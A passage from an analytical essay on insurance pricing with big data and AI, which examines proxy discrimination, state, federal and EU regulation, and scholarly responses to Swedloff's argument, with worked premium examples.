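This last stage appears flawed, because the draft has insurers model premiums rather than losses. In the pool, everyone pays $510 and flagged people pay another $317, so the proxy flag alone determines the premium. Adding race to the model wouldn't change the flag's effect, and the flag would pass even though it predicts losses only by identifying members of the group. If insurers modeled losses instead, the flag's effect would fall to zero once race was included, and the test would detect the proxy. Real premium formulas are more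 complicated, and a simple regression would fit them imperfectly, so adding race would shift some effects for technical reasons. Under the draft, even a trivial shift would count against the insurer.

Estimating race introduces another error. If the method correctly identified 80 percent of the protected group and wrongly included 5 percent of everyone else, and its mistakes were unrelated to price, the measured gap in the pool would shrink from $270 to about $200. Swedloff's privacy rule would also need an exception for inferences that insurers use only to test their prices, because insurers would be inferring something they are often not allowed to ask about. The alternative is to collect data on race directly, but Colorado's legislators stated that nothing in the act requires insurers to do so.

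The Colorado Division of Insurance had still not adopted a testing rule for any line of insurance by June 2026. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in the 2024 and 2025 annual reports, but expected descriptions in later reports. The next version withdrew that expectation. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026), a summary by the compliance firm ResourcePro, the Division extended the waiver to car and health insurers and left it in place for each line until testing rules exist.

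For now, Colorado mainly regulates procedures. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use outside data to have board oversight, an inventory of data and models, ongoing checks on model performance, and a process for choosing vendors. Each company summarizes its compliance every year in at most ten pages. The regulation covers car insurers' telematics data but not home insurance, where Swedloff saw a strong case for spreading risk. Its framework targets racial discrimination, while the statute also protects other traits.

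Customers get something a little like the hearings he suggested. When outside data lead to an adverse decision, the insurer must use its complaint process to give people the information they need "to take meaningful action". The statute's provision for publication is weaker. It makes insurers' filings confidential and allows, but doesn't require, the commissioner to release combined or anonymous data.

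### New York and the NAIC

New York revised its approach in July 2024 with a circular letter on underwriting and pricing that applies beyond life insurance. Under the letter, insurers should check whether their outside data or AI systems act as proxies for protected classes, and whether they have a disproportionate adverse effect. If insurers find such an effect, they should look for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory method that would meet the same business need. This answers much of Swedloff's criticism of the 2019 letter, because insurers have to examine results as well as variables. However, they may still keep a disproportionate effect they can justify, and they do the testing themselves.

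The NAIC took a lighter approach in its model bulletin of December 2023, which applies only in states that adopt it. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written program for governing their AI systems. Regulators encourage them to test for errors and unfair discrimination but set no limit on price differences between groups.

The NAIC's draft questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, would give examiners information on how widely a company uses AI, how it manages the risks, which models it considers high-risk and what data those models use. That could help build the technical capacity Swedloff called for. But even complete answers might not show whether black customers pay more than white customers with the same expected losses.

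### Two federal approaches

In 2014 Swedloff's best example of a law that regulates outcomes was a 2013 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Under the rule, a housing practice with a discriminatory effect could be illegal even without discriminatory intent, and HUD applied this to home insurance. Swedloff presumed that the rule would stop insurers from charging people of color more even when the rates matched their risk. He overstated its effect, because companies could defend a practice as necessary for a legitimate interest if no less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest.

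HUD weakened its disparate-impact rule in 2020, restored the earlier approach in 2023 and proposed in January 2026 to delete the rule and leave the matter to the courts. Plaintiffs do not depend entirely on the rule, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. But the rule gives home insurance customers little lasting protection, because it changes with the administration.

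Health insurance shows that rules about inputs can still work. The Affordable Care Act lets insurers in the individual market vary prices by only a short list of facts, which includes age, tobacco use and geography but not gender. An algorithm therefore can't set prices using shopping data as a proxy for a forbidden fact. Geography can still stand in for race, and low-risk customers pay more than they would under finer pricing. But Swedloff's claim that regulators must look at outputs "rather than" inputs holds only where the law doesn't limit insurers to a fixed list of facts.

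### Europe's delayed duties

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the systems and examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Insurers that use these systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The act does not itself limit how much more one group may pay than another.

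These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to insurance pricing. One provision allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, which comes close to what Swedloff asked for in 2020.

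## How have other scholars used and disputed the argument?

Peter Siegelman, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, doubted that big data would change insurance as much as many people feared. His *Information & Equilibrium in Insurance Markets with Big Data* appears just before Swedloff's article in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal. It addresses a related question and is not a reply, though Swedloff thanks him for comments.

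### Could prediction become too good?

Siegelman imagined a village of 100 identical houses, each worth $200,000 with a 25 percent chance of being destroyed by the next earthquake. Every owner would gladly pay $50,000 for full cover. Then someone invents a perfect forecast that identifies the 25 houses that will fall. The other 75 owners no longer need insurance, and the 25 can buy it only for $200,000, the full value of their houses, so nobody buys any. The villagers would have voted to ban the forecast before it existed.

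He thought this far-fetched for most real risks. Two economists tried to predict people's later earnings from 108 facts known when they left high school, and explained only a quarter of the variation. House fires are even harder to predict. About 26 in every 10,000 American houses have one each year. If an algorithm found that women with poor high school grades who subscribe to *Soldier of Fortune* magazine were 100 times as likely to have a fire, 74 percent of them would still have no fire that year. (Siegelman used a lower starting rate and got 91 percent.) Huntington's disease is different because a single gene determines who gets it, but medical researchers found that gene without big data.

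This answers the fear that insurers will predict people's losses with near certainty, but Swedloff's argument doesn't depend on that. In the invented pool of 1,000 customers, a crude proxy raised the protected group's average premium from $580 to $796, even though no customer's losses were close to certain.

Siegelman's other argument is closer to Swedloff's concerns because it is about insurers that know more than their customers. Suppose half of all customers have a 40 percent chance of losing $100 and the other half have a 30 percent chance. Insurers know which group each customer is in, but customers know only the average, so $35 seems fair to all of them. If an insurer offers a low-risk customer $34, she can work out that she is low-risk and shop around until someone charges her $30. The insurer gains nothing by offering the lower price, so the shared price of $35 may survive.

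The sketch doesn't explain why an insurer would keep offering $35 to someone it expects to cost $40, when it could raise its price and let a rival take the loss. It also works only if customers can infer their own risk from a one-dollar discount. Siegelman acknowledged that theory equally allows separate prices, and warned readers to distrust confident forecasts about insurance markets, including his own.

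He was more hopeful about new kinds of cover, an idea he took from the economist Robert Shiller. An insurer could cover a homeowner against a fall in her neighborhood's average house price. It can't sensibly cover any fall in the value of her own house, because she would stop maintaining it. If a $300,000 house loses 30 percent of its value while the neighborhood loses 20 percent, the policy pays $60,000 and the owner bears the other $30,000, so she still has a reason to maintain the house. This needs detailed data on thousands of sales, but the payout doesn't depend on anything personal about her. The premium could still raise Swedloff's question, since people in declining neighborhoods would presumably pay more.

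### Eight interests and a short list

Helveston (2016), in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Big Data*, made fuller use of Swedloff's article, citing it for the benefits of classification, the danger that nobody will know why some customers pay more, and the analysis regulators would need to detect discrimination. He included these points in a longer list of interests that big data affects. In his view, big data should help with actuarial fairness and preventing losses, but it threatens personal autonomy, non-discrimination, justice, the efficient use of resources, privacy and good faith.

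The most important addition to Swedloff's argument concerns autonomy. Helveston gave the hypothetical example of data showing that Tea Party supporters drive worse than average and Roman Catholics drive better. If insurers priced on this, people would have a reason to leave a group or hide their membership. Secrecy might make this worse, because people who don't know what counts against them may avoid anything that could. Swedloff thought the only objection to an unrecognized proxy would be the unfair burden it imposes. If Helveston is right, such a proxy can also make people more timid, including people whose premiums never change.

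Helveston's efficiency argument is weaker. An insurer might require a storage company to install security cameras that cost more than they save, because the company pays for them while the insurer gets much of the benefit. But the company could switch to a rival that charged slightly more and didn't require cameras, so the argument works only where customers have little choice of insurer. The example is also awkward for Helveston because it involves commercial insurance, which he wanted regulators to leave alone.

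For consumer insurance, he proposed that the law list the facts an insurer may use and forbid all others, as the Affordable Care Act does for health insurance. The law might let a home insurer use only the building's size and materials, local property prices, regional disaster risk and the applicant's credit history. Regulators would also review changes to policy terms, and insurers could not use personal data to handle claims. The last rule addresses a possibility Swedloff set aside, that an insurer might predict which customers would accept $7,000 for a $10,000 loss.

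Swedloff wanted regulators to examine the prices a model produces, while Helveston mainly wanted to restrict the facts insurers could put into it. Helveston's approach is easier to enforce because insurers may use only the facts on a permitted list, and nobody has to find out which customers belong to a protected group. But the permitted facts can still burden some groups more than others. Helveston suggested in a footnote that regulators could check each listed fact for this problem and remove or correct it. That is manageable for a list of five facts but may not be for thousands, and he conceded that so short a list was probably unrealistic.

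Credit scores show why it matters to check whether pricing criteria discriminate. Helveston cited a Federal Trade Commission report, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), as evidence that some suspected criteria do not discriminate by race or income. The commission found that adding credit scores to a car insurance model raised the average predicted risk of African American customers by about 10 percent. When it accounted for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, the increase was still about 9 percent. The scores were therefore not mainly a proxy for race, but African American customers would still pay more on average.

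### Proxy or coincidence?

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz based their 2020 article, *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, on that distinction. They cited Swedloff's 2014 article in a footnote as background on insurers' use of complex algorithms, and also cited his 2020 article, then forthcoming, on how algorithms ignore explanations. Their article changes what his proposals would have to do, though they did not present it as an answer to his work.

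Their definition of proxy discrimination, the source of Hellman's statistical account, is narrower than disparate impact. It covers a neutral rule only if the rule is useful to the company at least partly because it burdens the protected group more heavily. In their main example, a life insurer's algorithm charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, inherited gene changes that greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Many members probably joined because the cancers run in their families.

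To illustrate the definition, suppose that, regardless of race, people with a variant have an expected loss of $1,200 a year and everyone else $400. Suppose also that a quarter of the Facebook group's members have a variant, compared with 1 percent of other applicants.

| Applicants compared | Expected loss, members | Expected loss, non-members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $600 | $408 | $192 |
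| Only people with a variant | $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 |
| Only people without one | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Only black applicants | $600 | $408 | $192 |

Once the insurer knows who has a variant, membership adds nothing to its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Knowing applicants' race doesn't change what membership predicts, so the insurer isn't using membership as a proxy for race, even if most of the people paying the extra $192 are black.

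Prince and Schwarcz wrote that legal scholars had largely overlooked or misunderstood this danger. That is a little ungenerous to Swedloff, who had described unintended and invisible proxies six years earlier. But he did not distinguish the price gaps these proxies cause from other price gaps, which weakens his remedies.

They argue that when the law bars insurers from using a trait that predicts losses, an algorithm will almost inevitably find proxies for it unless permitted data captures the same information more directly. How long the algorithm relies on proxies depends on why the trait predicts losses. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness, so no amount of other data will make it irrelevant. Sex predicts young people's car claims largely because young women tend to drive more carefully, and until recently insurers could not measure care. In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial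 Intelligence*, a set of slides for state insurance legislators, Prince (2020) gave the example of a car insurer's algorithm that uses data on who shops at a men's clothing store. If the insurer can record sudden braking, the shopping data becomes less useful.

So collecting more data sometimes makes prices less discriminatory. This complicates efforts to protect customers simply by limiting what insurers know, and it is an argument for telematics that Swedloff didn't make.

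The narrower definition also helps with the question of whether a line of insurance should spread risk, which Swedloff left to legislators. When a state forbids insurers to charge domestic violence victims more, even though they have higher losses, it has already decided that other customers should share the cost. Prince and Schwarcz argue that laws of this kind exist to prevent an outcome, so it hardly matters whether an insurer causes it knowingly. They agree with Swedloff that an opaque algorithm may cause less stigma, but they don't think this excuses the algorithm.

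### What the distinction does to the remedies

Prince and Schwarcz list ordinary disparate-impact liability among the ineffective solutions. Because a hidden proxy predicts losses, an insurer can usually claim a legitimate purpose for using it, and this defense gets stronger the more accurately the proxy predicts them.

One remedy they favor is a model that removes only the proxy effect. The insurer includes the protected trait when it estimates the model, so that other facts don't act as stand-ins for it. It then sets prices as if everyone had the average value of that trait. In the invented pool, the paper-towel flag no longer affects the price. One customer in five belongs to the group, so everyone pays $500 plus a fifth of the $400 difference in expected losses, or $580. Swedloff's 2014 ban on any extra burden leads to the same price.

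The two rules give different results when there is no proxy, as with the group that drives farther to work. If its members drive 15,000 miles a year, everyone else drives 10,000, and each mile adds five cents to expected losses, the group pays $250 more on average. The corrected model keeps that difference. Swedloff's ban would remove it, so people who drive less would have to subsidize those who drive more.

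For most car insurance, the narrower rule seems better. It stops insurers from getting around a legal ban but still lets them consider how much people drive. But it does nothing for someone who pays more because past discrimination left her with a long commute. Helping her would require Swedloff's broader rule or some form of aid outside insurance.

Swedloff's method is still a useful first step, because a regulator who has data on prices and group membership can find a price gap between groups without knowing what caused it. But Prince and Schwarcz admit that working out whether a proxy is responsible is "immensely difficult" in practice. Sex, for example, predicts lifespan partly because of biology, partly because of smoking and dangerous jobs, and partly because of things nobody can measure. Prince and Schwarcz also want companies to collect data on protected traits, and in some cases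 to share it with regulators or publish summaries. Swedloff proposed something similar the same year.

### The case for tracking drivers

Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the strongest opposing case in *Privacy Protection, At What Cost?* (2023). He argues that telematics, in which insurers track how people drive and set prices accordingly, makes people drive more safely, cuts fatal accidents by almost a third, and makes premiums fairer and more affordable. California prohibits this kind of pricing and other states restrict it, largely to protect privacy. Ben-Shahar concludes that this resistance is a mistake because the benefits far outweigh the harm to privacy.

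Good field evidence supports part of this. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American car insurer that offered drivers a possible discount for accepting temporary tracking. They compared drivers' claims during and after tracking, using untracked customers to account for other changes. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and the drivers who signed up became about 30 percent safer while they were tracked.

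The drivers were volunteers, so people forced into tracking might respond differently. The result covers only claims during the tracking period, so it does not show that good habits last. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019), in *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, found that customers of another tracking program braked hard 21 percent less often after six months but did not drive significantly fewer miles, so people seem to find it easier to change how they drive than how much they drive.

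Swedloff can accept most of this, because he made an exception for risky conduct that customers can see and control. If tracking prevents close to 30 percent of accidents, a general privacy objection to it looks weak. The safety gains weaken his argument about unequal prices less, because a regulator can't tell from an average improvement whether night-shift workers pay more for trips they can't avoid. Ben-Shahar's case also doesn't extend to shopping records or web searches, since basing prices on those prevents no crashes.

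Jin and Vasserman's work fits less well with Swedloff's 2020 worry about insurers that keep driving records to themselves. In their model of the market, if the insurer had to make its data public, it would have less reason to pay drivers for the data, so fewer drivers would be tracked and consumers would be worse off. This result comes from a simulation, and it concerns public release rather than a driver's right to take her own record elsewhere. But if many drivers used that right, it could weaken the insurer's incentive in the same way.

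### Has finer pricing broken up the pool?

In that study, the untracked pool did not collapse. Many drivers were reluctant to accept tracking even when they stood to gain, so refusing it was not a sign that a driver was dangerous. This protection could disappear if tracking became routine.

*How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie, Gellman and colleagues, 2024) compares how home insurers price wildfire risk. Those with cruder measures of risk charged relatively high prices in dangerous areas or did not sell there. They had good reason to be cautious, because better-informed rivals could leave them with the riskiest houses. In this market, detailed data seems to have helped keep insurance available, although it presumably raised prices for the most exposed houses.

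In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and Weill (2024) used data on about 70 million home insurance policies to estimate that people with poor credit paid 24 percent more than people with excellent credit for the same cover. Credit scores affected premiums about as much as disaster risk did. When Washington State banned insurers from using credit information, the link between credit scores and premiums weakened considerably. Insurers could in principle have rebuilt the missing score from other facts, as Prince and Schwarcz would predict, but they apparently did not fully do so. Banning a variable can therefore still change what people pay, at least while insurers rely on fairly conventional models.
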